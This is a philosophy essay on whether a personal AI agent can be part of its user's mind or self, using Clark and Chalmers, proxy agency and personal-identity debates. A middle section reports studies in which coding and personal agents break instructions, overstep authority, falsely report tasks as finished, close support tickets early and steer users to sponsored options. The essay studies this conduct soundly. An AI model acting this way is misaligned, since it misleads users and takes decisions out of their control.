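Stronge (2026) argues in *The ethics of extension* that if people's phones are part of their minds, then many people are renting part of their minds. Stronge criticizes Clark and Chalmers for overlooking the companies that design the devices and profit from their use, and wants core tools for thinking to be run as public services or controlled by their users, for example as agents that work on a person's own computer. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks policymakers either to ensure that agents work for their users or to make sure that users know when they don't. It distinguishes whether an agent works for its user from whether it does what its makers intend. An agent that reliably earned the provider's commission would do what its makers intend but might not work for its user.

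We can't tell from ownership alone whether something is part of a person. A prosthetic leg rented by the month would be as much a part of its wearer as one she had bought. The company that rents out the leg usually can't make it walk her to a particular shop, but an agent's owner can set what it searches for, so it matters who owns the agent. If Mara ran the agent at home and nobody could alter the score without her consent, the commission would disappear, but the random errors and the landlord with the sofa would remain.

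### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generative AI fits neither the usual account of extended thinking nor the account of two people thinking together. They coin the word "midtended", from "intended" and "extended", for cases between the two. Their opening example is a speaker who can't find the right word for a philosopher's prose. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The word expresses an opinion the speaker did hold, and it is now the speaker's own. An AI system could offer the word in place of the colleague.

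By their definition, a person is producing something, such as a sentence, and a generative system's contributions become part of her intentionally producing it, while she keeps some sense of being its author. She has to take up what the system offers as she goes, so working at the same time as the system isn't enough.

Such cases vary in width and depth. Width is how much of the person's context and history the system draws on, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever written. Depth is how finely the system's contributions are mixed with hers. At the shallow end, the system provides a finished product, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare to a conversation. Midtended thinking happens deeper, at the level of single words or movements. A device that intervened in the brain would be deeper still.

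By these measures Mara's agent is wide but shallow, since it has years of her correspondence but hands her a finished lease. They would presumably class the bargaining with conversation, alongside their example of a mother who picks out a decoration her child has asked for. The mother knows her child's taste very well, but she still does the picking. The agent would contribute more intimately if Mara were writing to the landlord herself, typed "I would like to renew for", and accepted the agent's suggestion of "two years".

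She may have been about to type those words anyway, or she may have been undecided and accepted them because they were there. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who is hesitating over the wine list when her smart glasses suggest a white wine to go with the fish. She likes that wine and might well have chosen it herself, but she might equally have chosen either of two others. The winery has paid for the suggestion. They fear that companies will sell access to people's intentions as they now sell access to people's attention.

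The wine example also shows a weakness in the definition, which depends on whether the person keeps some sense of authorship. A well-timed paid suggestion would leave that sense intact. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept this, and say that feeling like the author doesn't make the result authentic. The definition also assumes that the system's contributions can be part of what the person does, which Adams and Aizawa deny. "Midtended" is a useful name for how an agent's words get into someone's intentions, but we still have to decide whether the intention to stay for two years was Mara's.

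### How often agents depart from what users want

The largest body of evidence comes from programming, where agents caught on early. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done, then ran a second check to remove claims that the logs didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts examined 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

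The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, usually by saying that something was finished when it wasn't. An episode could fall into more than one category. The misreadings are closest to Mara's case. In 44% of them, the developer left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible, as Mara's agent did when she asked it to renew her lease without saying for how long.

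About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. The overall rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but cases where the agent broke instructions or misreported its work made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended after the developer pushed back, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. The method partly explains that contrast, because an episode counted only if the developer objected. The study therefore left out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained, as well as mistakes that nobody noticed.

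*Babysitting AI Agents* covers a wider range of complaints, though most of them also come from programmers. It searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents departing from what their users expected. The largest groups concerned agents that wasted time and money or stopped too early (29%) and agents that ignored instructions or plans (27%). Agents overstepped their authority in 16% of the accounts. Only 2% described an agent that appeared to succeed but missed the purpose of its task. In one case, users judged an agent by how fast it resolved support requests, and it began marking requests as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

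These shares don't measure how common each failure is, because people post about what annoys them and can only post about what they notice. In a follow-up, 73 experienced users of agents rated descriptions of the failures. The more serious they judged a kind of failure to be, the harder they expected it to be to notice. If the agent chose a lease because it had overrated it, the mistake would be very hard to notice, because the lease would look good and Mara would never see the better one.

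### Whether correction restores parity

Inga sometimes misremembers, but her memory is still hers, perhaps partly because she can notice and correct her mistakes. If Mara can correct her agent, its errors may be no more foreign to her than Inga's are to Inga.

People want the chance to correct an agent before it acts. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. Most students thought the email was adequate or good, yet all 20 named the missing confirmation as the risky part. One objected despite having told the agent to send it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.50 for a task in which it recommended one of three internships.

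That makes sense if the danger is an embarrassing email, since the students could ignore a recommendation. But they kept tighter control over the final step than over the choice, and an optimizer's errors enter when it chooses. If the agent picks from the hundred leases and shows Mara the winner before signing, and she can see exactly what it is worth to her and refuses anything worse than an average lease, she will refuse about once in 101 cases. Her approval protects her from a bad lease but does almost nothing to get her the better ones she never sees. If the agent showed her its five highest-scoring leases and she picked the best, she would end up with one worth about 2.3 on average, which recovers most of the value she lost to the errors. This works equally well against a commission, as long as the agent describes the five leases honestly.

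Mara could instead correct the score by telling the agent how much her freedom to move is worth. This would change how it ranks every lease, and is the closest thing to changing her own mind. It works only if the correction lasts. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept breaking an instruction after repeated complaints. When one session contained a problem of any kind, not only a broken instruction, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, though some projects may be harder than others. Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried telling their models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models came closer to doing so but still fell short. In most cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended the sponsored flight more, often over 90% of the time.

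Whether you can correct something doesn't settle whether it is part of you. An editor can correct a manuscript that isn't part of her, and people can't remove every bias from their own brains. An agent might also change the preferences its principal uses to correct it. But correction can answer the worry about optimizing. If the agent's errors are random and Mara can adjust the score when she finds them, she is much like someone who learns to distrust her first impression of a sunny flat. A commission is different, because she may not know about it, and the company that could remove it earns more by leaving it in.

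## Whether one agent can be part of another

Some people would deny that Mara's agent could be part of her even if its provider took no commissions. The agent pursues a good deal and comes back with a signed lease. Something that pursues goals looks like a partner or a representative, who works with or for a person but isn't part of her. This objection assumes that Mara's agent has goals of its own, and that nothing with its own goals can be part of someone else.

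### Spouses, waiters and secretaries

Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why one person's mental states couldn't partly consist of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They cite a newspaper article about John Wooden, a basketball coach who attended the final rounds of the US college championship with his wife, Nell, 36 years in a row. He rarely remembered names, so Nell, who rarely forgot one, recognized people for him in the crowded lobbies.

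Clark and Chalmers write that such a relationship depends on "a high degree of trust, reliance, and accessibility". Two people may have this in only one area of life. The waiter at a woman's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about which meals she likes best, and perhaps even some of her desires. A secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might likewise hold someone's beliefs. In a footnote, Clark and Chalmers cautiously allow something similar for a patient who always defers to her doctor about her illness.

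The claim is only that some of Nell's memories also served as John's beliefs. She had many other memories and plans that didn't, so the claim doesn't make Nell herself part of John. Something with its own goals can therefore contribute to a person's mind without becoming part of that person as a whole. Information stored by Mara's agent could serve as her belief that her lease ends in May, even if the agent were as independent as Nell.

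But these examples are about what the other person knows. If the waiter brought fish because he thought his customer should eat less meat, we would say he had chosen her dinner, even if he knew her tastes well. Mara's agent did something similar when it chose a longer term.

### Extenders and collaborators

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold use a notation to separate extension from collaboration. If A is a person and E is something she uses, A[E] is the person as extended by E, and it describes what she can do as an individual with E among her resources. A + E is the collective that the two make up, and it describes what the pair can do. The same person and machine could fit either of these descriptions. A ← E stands for a person whom E replaces or overrides.

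Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation as an example. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a program and gets back a finished text has outsourced the job. She might instead let the program translate the easy sentences, translate the ones she expects it to get wrong herself, and correct whatever makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, the result can be much better than either could manage alone, and the program extends her. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say the program's lack of autonomy is crucial, because otherwise this would be a collaboration. Telakivi and colleagues agree that an extender is not autonomous. They regard it as part of a hybrid that is autonomous as a whole, so what the hybrid does is not shared agency.

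Mara's agent seems to fail this standard by definition. That is a reason not to call the agent an extender, but it doesn't show that an autonomous thing is never part of a person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't apply the standard strictly, since they accept that a parent can extend a child, and parents are clearly autonomous. The requirement makes more sense if it concerns E's role in a particular task. A parent who supplies a word a child is looking for leaves the child in charge of the sentence, but a parent who writes the child's essay takes over. Similarly, an AI agent could extend Mara in one task and replace her in the next.

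"Autonomous" can also mean something else. For Ferreira, an agent is autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it, as with a program that plays a game against itself. Mara can revoke her agent's mandate, so in this sense it isn't autonomous, however much it decides for her. But she could also dismiss a human negotiator, and that wouldn't make the negotiator part of her. The amount that Mara leaves open is a better guide:

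| Mara's instruction | What she leaves to the agent | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| "Offer another year at the old rent, and sign if they accept" | Sending and signing | A[E] |
| "Help me write an offer" | Suggestions that she accepts, rejects or reworks | A[E] |
| "Accept two years if the rent falls by at least 5%" | Finding out whether the landlord will agree | Mostly A[E] |
| "Renew my lease" | The length and the rent | A + E |
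| "Look after my housing" | Whether to renew at all | A + E, close to A ← E |

Mara said "renew my lease" and got back a finished contract, much as the reader of the novel got back a finished text. If she had said that she would accept two years for a 5% discount, the agent, running the same software, might have signed exactly the same lease, but she would have thought of the trade and set the discount herself.

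Trust therefore has two opposite effects. The more Mara trusts what the agent tells her, the better it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. But as she comes to trust its decisions, she will probably give it shorter instructions, which moves their arrangement down the table, away from extension.

### Acting together and acting through someone

A + E covers both people who do something together and people who act for one another. Philosophers call the first relation shared agency, and it requires a joint intention. On Michael Bratman's account, each person intends that they do the thing together, partly because the other intends it too, their plans for doing it fit together, and all this is out in the open between them. Two people who both want to paint a house together don't share an intention to do so if one insists on red, the other on blue, and neither will give way. On Élisabeth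 Pacherie's less demanding account, it can be enough that each person thinks of herself as a member of a team and works out her part by asking what the team should do.

Mara and her agent might come close to this while they draft an offer together. But while the agent bargains, Mara has no role and no plan that could fit with the agent's.

Acting for someone is closer to what happens. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) analyses cases in which one party's act counts as another's because the other authorized it. For example, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. Outsiders also have to accept the arrangement. A spokesperson's words count as a group's announcement only if the audience can recognize that she is speaking in that role. Similarly, a message from Mara's agent can commit her only if the landlord's side treats it as hers.

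Some proxies only deliver a message, while others decide what to say or do. Ludwig gives the example of an investor who lets someone else manage his investments as she thinks best. He counts as buying and selling the shares she trades for him. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally make those particular trades. Likewise, Mara intentionally renewed her lease, and she agreed to a longer term, though not intentionally. Some descriptions of what a proxy does don't apply to the person represented. When legislators vote on a bill, the citizens they represent act through them but don't vote on it, and Mara likewise didn't bargain with anyone.

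Proxy agency therefore supports much of what defenders of extension wanted to say about the lease, without making the agent part of Mara. It explains how the renewal can be something she did and why the lease's longer term seems less fully hers.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, argues that acting by proxy combines two intentional acts, the principal's authorizing something and the proxy's doing it, and so differs from both individual and group agency. Someone who sells her house through an estate agent takes part in the sale along with him, but the two don't become a group agent. Because he makes his own decisions, she acts through him rather than using him as she would use a map. If Mara's agent is a proxy in this sense, it is a second party to the renewal. By contrast, Mara doesn't have to authorize her hand to sign or her memory to remind her of a date. But the agent's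 need for permission is weak evidence that it is a second party, because a password manager needs permission too.

On both accounts, a proxy must be an agent that acts intentionally. Garcia-Godinez adds that it must accept the role. If Mara's agent can't act intentionally or accept a role, strictly speaking it isn't a proxy either.

### Whether the agent has goals of its own

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that language models are at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if we can make sense of its behaviour by interpreting it as having the corresponding belief or desire. The prefix leaves open whether the system really believes or wants anything. Mara's agent presumably quasi-believes that her lease ends in May and quasi-desires a lower rent, since that is the natural way to interpret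 its messages to the landlord's agent.

There is good evidence that such descriptions are useful, at least for beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and how social science experiments turned out. They made 16 requests of each model about every case, some for an estimate of how likely something was and others for a decision. They tried to predict some of the answers from the others by assuming that all of them depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

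In some requests, Smolin and Wilder also told the model what was at stake, for example how much worse it would be to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm. The same approach still predicted the best models' decisions well, even when it had to carry over from stakes described this way to stakes given as betting odds. This suggests that a capable model can estimate the facts itself and take from its user how much each kind of mistake matters. Mara would want her agent to work this way, estimating for itself what the landlord will accept but using her judgment of how much the freedom to move is worth. But the study tested only yes-or-no questions, and we learn less from it about which outcomes models favor when nobody has told them the stakes.

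Even simple systems can have quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that we could credit ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, with a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to. An autofocus camera has a quasi-desire for a sharp picture, but nobody would call it the photographer's partner. So quasi-desires alone aren't enough to make something a partner. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defends the stronger claim that, on a wide range of theories, AI agents built on language models can have real beliefs and desires.

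Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are agents in the full sense. They use the same enactivist conditions as Tomczyk, and their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts, so some chemicals are good for it and others are bad, and it steers towards the good ones. A language model does not produce or maintain itself. Engineers choose the error measure used to train it, and it loses nothing if it fails. It also mostly reacts to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that memory, planning and tools make it more of a source of its own behaviour. A personal agent that watches for price drops goes further in that direction, but they would presumably still call it an automaton, something that carries out complicated operations without any purposes of its own.

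If they are right, Mara's agent has no goals of its own, and the objection fails. But it doesn't follow that the agent is part of her. Barandiaran and Almendros mention a nurse who looks after a patient. The nurse's actions serve the patient's needs, but they aren't the patient's actions. An automaton could look after Mara in the same way.

The agent could also work against Mara without wanting anything for itself, if it was pursuing the provider's goals. To earn the provider a commission, it would steer her towards a worse flat whether or not it cared about the money. We should therefore worry more about whether the agent's goals are Mara's than about whether they are its own.

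### Parts of a person that pursue goals

Even if the agent does have goals, defenders of extension can reply that people already contain systems with goals. Part of Mara's brain keeps her body temperature steady, and it will make her shiver when she would rather look calm. Hunger sends her to the fridge when she has decided to eat less. If a quasi-desire is enough for having a goal, these systems have goals that sometimes conflict with what Mara has decided, but they are still part of her.

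This shows that something with its own goals can be part of a person. It doesn't show that Mara's agent is part of her, because a tapeworm inside her would also pursue its own goals and wouldn't be part of her. We need to know what makes Mara's hunger part of her when a tapeworm isn't, and whether that also applies to her agent.

One answer is that Mara's parts keep one another alive. The system that controls her temperature, for example, depends on the body it protects. But the agent runs on a provider's servers, and might go on bargaining over her flat after she died, until someone cancelled it. Clark and Chalmers would reject this answer, because a neural implant isn't alive either and they count its work as thinking.

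Barandiaran and Almendros also describe a less biological kind of unity, in which a person is a network of habits that support one another and last because she keeps acting on them. Her goals belong to this network. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right partly because doing so maintains that identity.

Mara's files could belong to such a network. They come from what she does and guide what she does next, and she has probably built other routines around consulting them. The model's preference for low rent fits less well, because it would stay the same if she never used the agent again, whereas a habit of her own would fade with disuse.

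Memory might also unite a person. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agents we talk to are best seen as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, not as the model or the hardware. Smolin and Wilder offer some support for this. They found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons, so it can be useful to attribute a belief to one running copy instead of to the model in general. In Mara's case, the relevant memory would be the record of her years of conversation with the agent, which may also hold some of her own beliefs. If it does, and Chalmers is right, the same record is part of Mara's memory and helps make her agent the particular quasi-agent it is.

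Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. As a result, two characters with different wishes take turns in one body. Mara and her agent, by contrast, share memories but not a body. Few people have such a close tie with a hired negotiator. But the Woodens shared memories too, and although John relied on Nell for names, that didn't mean he made her decisions.

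A better answer starts from the need to act. Christine Korsgaard has argued that a person has to settle conflicts among her motives because she has only one body to act with. If Mara is hungry and exhausted, she can't cook and sleep at the same time. Mara and her agent face a similar limit, because she can't take a two-year lease and stay free to leave after one year. If the agent asks her about the tradeoff before signing, or gives proper weight to her wish to move when it scores the leases, the conflict is settled before anyone acts. In that respect, the agent's preference for low rent is like her hunger, which has to compete with her other wants before she cooks anything.

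In the case described, the agent signed without asking Mara. If it also gave no weight to her freedom to move, one side of the conflict acted and nothing settled it. Similarly, when dust makes Mara sneeze, part of her causes the sneeze regardless of whether she wanted to be quiet, and we don't say she decided to sneeze. So even if the agent were part of her, a trade made this way would be more like a sneeze than a decision.

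## Whether the self extends when the mind does

A sneeze at least comes from Mara's own body. A trade by her agent comes from her in the same way only if Mara herself, and not just her memory, includes software running on a provider's servers. Near the end of their paper, Clark and Chalmers say that an extended mind seems to imply an extended self.

### From beliefs to the person who has them

Clark and Chalmers count Mara's stored beliefs, such as where she went to school, as part of who she is even when she isn't thinking about them. So her self already includes more than she is conscious of, and if some of her beliefs are outside her skin, her self extends beyond her skin too. They argue that anyone who disagrees has to limit the self to what a person is conscious of right now, which would leave little to connect Mara today with Mara last year. The philosopher Brie Gertler likewise thinks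 the real dispute is whether passing mental states alone define the self, or stored ones do as well.

But some of Mara's beliefs could be stored in her agent's files without being part of her. Olson argues in *The Extended Self* that an extended self follows from an extended mind only if thinkers are literally bundles of mental states. If Mara is a bundle of beliefs, memories and wishes, and some of the bundle is in her agent's files, part of her is there. If she is a human animal that has beliefs, one of them could depend on a file in a data centre while all of her was in her kitchen. Robert Wilson defends extended beliefs but takes a similar view of the people who have them, as Heersmink explains in *Varieties of the extended self*.

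A year before his paper with Chalmers, Clark was less sure whether the self extends when the mind does. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, quotes Clark's earlier answer, "Yes and No". Clark said no because what someone is conscious of depends only on her brain, and yes because conscious moments are only snapshots of a longer-lasting psychological profile. Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed selves*, notes that Clark also left open whether agency extends.

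Chalmers allows for both answers in an interview, *What is Extended Mind?* (Kuhn and Chalmers, 2018). He calls himself a Cartesian at core, and thinks there is an inner conscious self at the base of everything else. But the ordinary notion of a person also includes her body and her unconscious mind, so he sees no reason why it couldn't include parts of her surroundings. On this view, the open question is whether the agent is part of Mara in the ordinary sense, as her hand and her forgotten French are. Answering yes wouldn't require claiming that her inner self is in the data centre.

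### Two candidates for Otto

Harris argues that the agent couldn't belong to her even in that sense, because of what makes someone the same person over time. Philosophers often attribute to John Locke the view that a later person is the same as an earlier one if she remembers the earlier one's experiences. This view has a well-known problem. Suppose an old woman remembers her wedding, and on her wedding day she remembered starting school, but she has since forgotten starting school. On this view, she is the same person as the bride, and the bride is the same person as the schoolgirl, but the old woman is not the same person as the schoolgirl.

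A worse problem comes from a thought experiment in which surgeons divide someone's brain and put each half into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories. On the memory view, both would be her, so they would also have to be the same person as each other, even though one might have a headache while the other felt fine. Harris concludes that any plausible account needs a rule against branching, so that if two separate people both continue an earlier person, neither is that person.

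Now suppose that Otto had no notebook on Monday, began to use one on Tuesday, and relies on it by Friday. According to Harris, there are two candidates for being Otto on Friday. One is the man on his own, who has a poor memory and looks things up by reading. The other is a larger individual consisting of the man and his notebook. Harris applies this to each account of identity in turn:

- **Psychological continuity.** Overlapping chains of memories and other mental links connect a person to her past. Both candidates have such links to Monday's Otto, so there is branching, and the larger individual isn't Otto.
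- **Narrative.** A person continues through a connected life story. Both candidates continue Otto's story, so the result is the same.
- **The brain.** A person continues if enough of her brain does. Both candidates have Otto's brain, so the result is again the same.

Olson holds a fourth view, animalism, that a person is a living human body. This view needs no such argument, since a notebook is never part of an organism.

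The rule against branching may have implausible consequences. Harris admits in a footnote that, on the psychological account, the man on his own isn't Monday's Otto either. Otto would then have ceased to exist on Tuesday because he began to use a notebook, which is hard to believe. The argument could also rule out ordinary growth. When Mara's wisdom tooth came in, the rest of her body was still there with all her memories. If we counted the rest of her body as a second candidate for being Mara, the tooth could never have become part of her. We don't count it because it is only most of Mara, not another person. Clark and Chalmers can say the same about Otto without his notebook. Harris therefore needs a separate reason to treat the man on his own as a complete person.

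Harris answers two attempts to avoid the rule. One relies on Robert Nozick's proposal that when there are several candidates, the one that most closely continues the earlier person is that person. Since Otto's own memory is failing, the man with the notebook might seem the closer match. Harris replies that the man still has to remember to carry the notebook, and that he shares his bad memory with Monday's Otto. In any case, the argument would help only people like Otto. Mara's memory is good, so if her agent vanished tonight, she would clearly still be the closest match tomorrow to the person she is today.

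The other attempt borrows from David Lewis, who thought that when a person divides, there were two people all along who shared a body until they separated. There could likewise be two Ottos, only one of whom extends into the notebook. But both would use the notebook in exactly the same way, and Clark and Chalmers hold that this use makes it part of a mind, so they couldn't say that it extends only one Otto.

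### Baker on persons and their bodies

In *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, Baker (2009) accepts that the notebook can be part of what carries one of Otto's beliefs, but denies that it becomes part of Otto, any more than the people someone brainstorms with become part of her. This gives a reason to treat Otto as complete without the notebook.

Baker holds that a person is a being with a first-person perspective, which in its full form is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. A person's body makes up the person but isn't identical to them, since they could survive the gradual replacement of its organs with artificial ones. Baker therefore accepts that a person can have artificial parts. But she objects to the idea that someone's parts change whenever they pick up a phone or put it down, because she can't see what would unify such a person over time.

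Baker also offers a rule of thumb for when a device is part of someone's body. It must work together with the parts that keep the body functioning, and it must be permanently in place, either under the skin or attached to it. An implant that restores hearing meets both conditions. A computer across the room doesn't, even if its user controls it by thought, and neither does any device the user can take off at night. Mara's agent clearly doesn't meet them either.

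The rule has some odd results. It excludes an artificial leg that its wearer removes before bed, though many people would call the leg part of her while she walks. If a brain implant communicates by radio with a computer in the user's pocket, the rule counts only the implant as part of her, even if the two devices share a single calculation. Baker's point about the first-person perspective is stronger. If Mara lost every file tonight, she would wake up tomorrow knowing that the loss had happened to her.

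### Life stories in outside records

Heersmink starts from what people remember about their lives instead of their bodies. He relies on Marya Schechtman's view that people become who they are by organizing their experiences into a life story. The story consists of memories, and if some of those memories are partly in photographs, diaries and other people, then so is the self. When researchers asked an old couple separately what show they had seen on their honeymoon, neither could say. When they tried together, the wife remembered that John Hanson was in it, which led her husband to the title, *Desert Song*.

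Heersmink's main evidence comes from people with memory disorders. SenseCam is a small camera that hangs around the neck and takes pictures automatically. In a 2007 study by Berry and colleagues, a patient with amnesia remembered events better, even in the long term, after reviewing the camera's pictures. In another project, researchers and families made films about the lives of twelve people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. Family members saw the films as a way to preserve their relatives' personhood.

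This shows that pictures help people remember, but not that they are part of anyone. Heersmink grants that the pictures in these studies seem to have worked as cues for memories still in the brain, but argues that if someone can't retrieve a memory without a cue, the cue is part of her memory system. Adams and Aizawa reject this step from needing something to having it as a part. His case is stronger for a patient who has lost the memory altogether and has only the record.

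Heersmink has a good answer to Baker's worry about people who keep changing their parts, which is that outside records often last longer than memories. A diary from twenty years ago still has the same words, while its writer's memory of that year has faded and changed. People with Alzheimer's disease sometimes arrange their homes so that everything they need is in a familiar place. Daniel Dennett wrote that moving them out separates them from large parts of their minds.

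Harris replies by citing Heersmink's 2018 concession that someone cut off from all her objects and companions would still have a core self, though with a thinner story. Harris takes this core self to be the second candidate that causes branching. The concession also suggests that the records enrich a self that exists without them.

Clowes starts from Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He asks whether internet systems could contribute to this ability, and calls a system that does so an exoself, a term from a novel by Greg Egan. A system might do this by helping someone tell her life story, by supporting the skills that define her, or by helping her examine and regulate what she does. Clowes imagines Talia, a tour guide in Lisbon who relies on her photos, her customized maps and her fitness tracker. He says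 she would not be the same person without them.

Becoming "a different person" can mean changing in character and habits, or it can mean being a different individual. Someone who stops drinking may become a different person in the first sense, but she still owes the money she borrowed before. Talia without her apps would be a different person only in that first sense. Much of the disagreement between Harris and Heersmink comes from the same ambiguity. Harris asks which individual on Friday is Otto, while a life story mostly describes what Otto is like. Mara's agent could shape what she is like in many ways, as her friends do, and still not be part of her.

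### When the provider swaps the model

Suppose the provider replaces the model behind Mara's agent but keeps all the files. Baker would say that nothing has happened to Mara, since her perspective and her body are the same. On the life-story view, whether anything has happened to her depends on how the model uses the files. Schechtman compares a person's past to an archive and her life story to a biography based on it. Mara's files are like the archive, and the new model is like a new biographer. The old model might have summarized her career change as a brave decision, and the new one might describe it as an escape from a bad manager. If she relies on these summaries to understand her own life, the provider has changed her life story by replacing the model.

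Patients in the SenseCam research cared about having control over the story. In one study, five of them compared all their pictures with a short selection that their partners had chosen and narrated. Three preferred the full set, and one was annoyed because her partner had picked things that mattered to him and not to her. Mara may not notice such a choice if her agent curates its memories in the background.

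Clowes gives a similar example. A modern Otto uses an app that takes him to his ten favourite places in New York in turn. The company changes the service and emails him the new terms, but he doesn't read them. The app now sends him to whichever places tourists rated highest last week, so he visits the Empire State Building day after day. Otto still trusts the app and uses it as smoothly as before. Clowes nevertheless calls it a doppelganger, a system that seems to be part of a person but undermines their ability to govern themselves. On his view, an unannounced swap could turn an agent that was part of Mara into one that isn't, without her feeling any difference.

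### When the agent has copies

A provider can also copy an agent, which nobody can yet do with a person. If Otto photocopied his notebook, there would still be one Otto, with two notebooks. Similarly, if Mara used one copy of her agent for housing and another for work, a defender of extension could say that she had two parts instead of one. One copy might come to record that she wants to move and the other that she wants to stay, but people often have conflicting wishes.

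Suppose a thief copies the agent and runs it on another server. At first the stolen copy has the same memories as the one Mara kept and the same connection to the original agent. But Mara has never consulted it and it doesn't guide anything she does, so on Clark and Chalmers's conditions it isn't part of her mind. The other copy is a candidate because she uses it. This suggests that if there is an extended Mara, its centre is the woman with the phone.

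Most personal agents also run on models that serve millions of people. If such a model were part of everyone who relied on it, they would all share a part, and a single update would alter millions of them at once. Clowes discusses a similar worry, raised by Kim Sterelny, about the map of the London Underground. A forgetful commuter might always have the map at hand and never question it, but it seems odd to call it part of her mind when millions of passengers use the same map without adding anything to it.

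Two people can share a part, as conjoined twins can share an organ. But the model, unlike Mara's files, need not contain anything particular to her. It is more like the English language, which isn't part of Mara, although her knowledge of it is part of her mind and she could hardly think as she does without it.

### When Mara dies

If Mara died in the night and nobody told the provider, her agent might sign the lease the next morning, in her name and as she had wanted. Someone who thinks a person is a bundle of mental states might say a small part of Mara was still acting.

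The idea that a person could survive death through their agent is hard to defend even on Clark and Chalmers's terms. Otto's notebook holds his beliefs because it guides what he does, so once he dies, the writing in it no longer counts as his beliefs. Harris adds that a combination of a person and a device depends on the living organism and can't outlast it. For Baker, Mara continues to exist only as long as her first-person perspective does, and her agent doesn't continue that perspective by signing a lease.

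Mara might still care what the agent does after her death. Harris mentions Derek Parfit's view that identity may not be what matters to us about the future, and that psychological connections may matter more. It could matter a great deal to Mara that the agent finish her half-written letters to her children. But people care about their wills in much the same way, without thinking that a will keeps part of them alive.

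### Possessions that feel like part of oneself

In marketing research, "extended self" has a different meaning. Heersmink's survey describes a 1988 paper in which Russell Belk argued that people's possessions can extend the self, and that this helps explain what they buy and why they grow attached to it. His examples include gifts, collections, pets and other people. William James had written in 1890 that a man's self, in the widest sense, includes his clothes, house, yacht and bank account, because he feels triumphant when they prosper and cast down when they don't.

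Belk wrote that possessions "literally" extend the self, but attachment is better evidence of how people think of themselves than of what they are made of. Heersmink points out that a thing can affect someone's emotions without being part of her. Feelings about the body can also be wrong. In the rubber hand illusion, a researcher strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber one at the same time, and after a few minutes the rubber hand feels like her own. Jim Ewing, an amputee whose artificial leg exchanges signals with his muscles and nerves, said that the leg had become part of him, and he has a much better claim. The feelings were similar, so the difference has to come from how the thing is connected to the person.

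If Mara feels lost without her agent and proud of the deals it makes, it is part of her extended self in Belk's sense, whatever philosophers decide. A company could learn from those feelings how unwilling she would be to leave its service, but not whether leaving would mean losing part of herself.

### Whether tampering with the agent is an assault

A blogger felt personally assaulted by a computer virus, while accepting that it was an offence against property (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017). If the self extends to the computer, that feeling might be correct. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person, and Stronge quotes Chalmers as saying that stealing his smartphone would be closer to assault than to theft.

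Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turn this idea into an argument with two premises:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is personal assault.
2. Outside devices can partly make up those faculties, if the person has integrated them properly.

They conclude that intentionally damaging such a device is plausibly an assault. But the argument has a gap, because the first premise is about parts of a person and the second is about parts of her faculties. Baker would accept that a device can help carry someone's thoughts and still deny that it is part of her. Harris suggests that the combination of person and device might be the victim, in which case the law would have to protect someone other than Mara.

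Carter and Palermos's best example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees only in black and white and hears colours through an antenna fixed to his skull. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. If they had damaged it so that every colour sounded like its opposite, it would be strange to treat this as mere damage to property. But the antenna is attached to his body and he wears it all the time, so it probably also passes Baker's test. The example therefore supports protecting Harbisson, but it doesn't show that anyone extends into a laptop.

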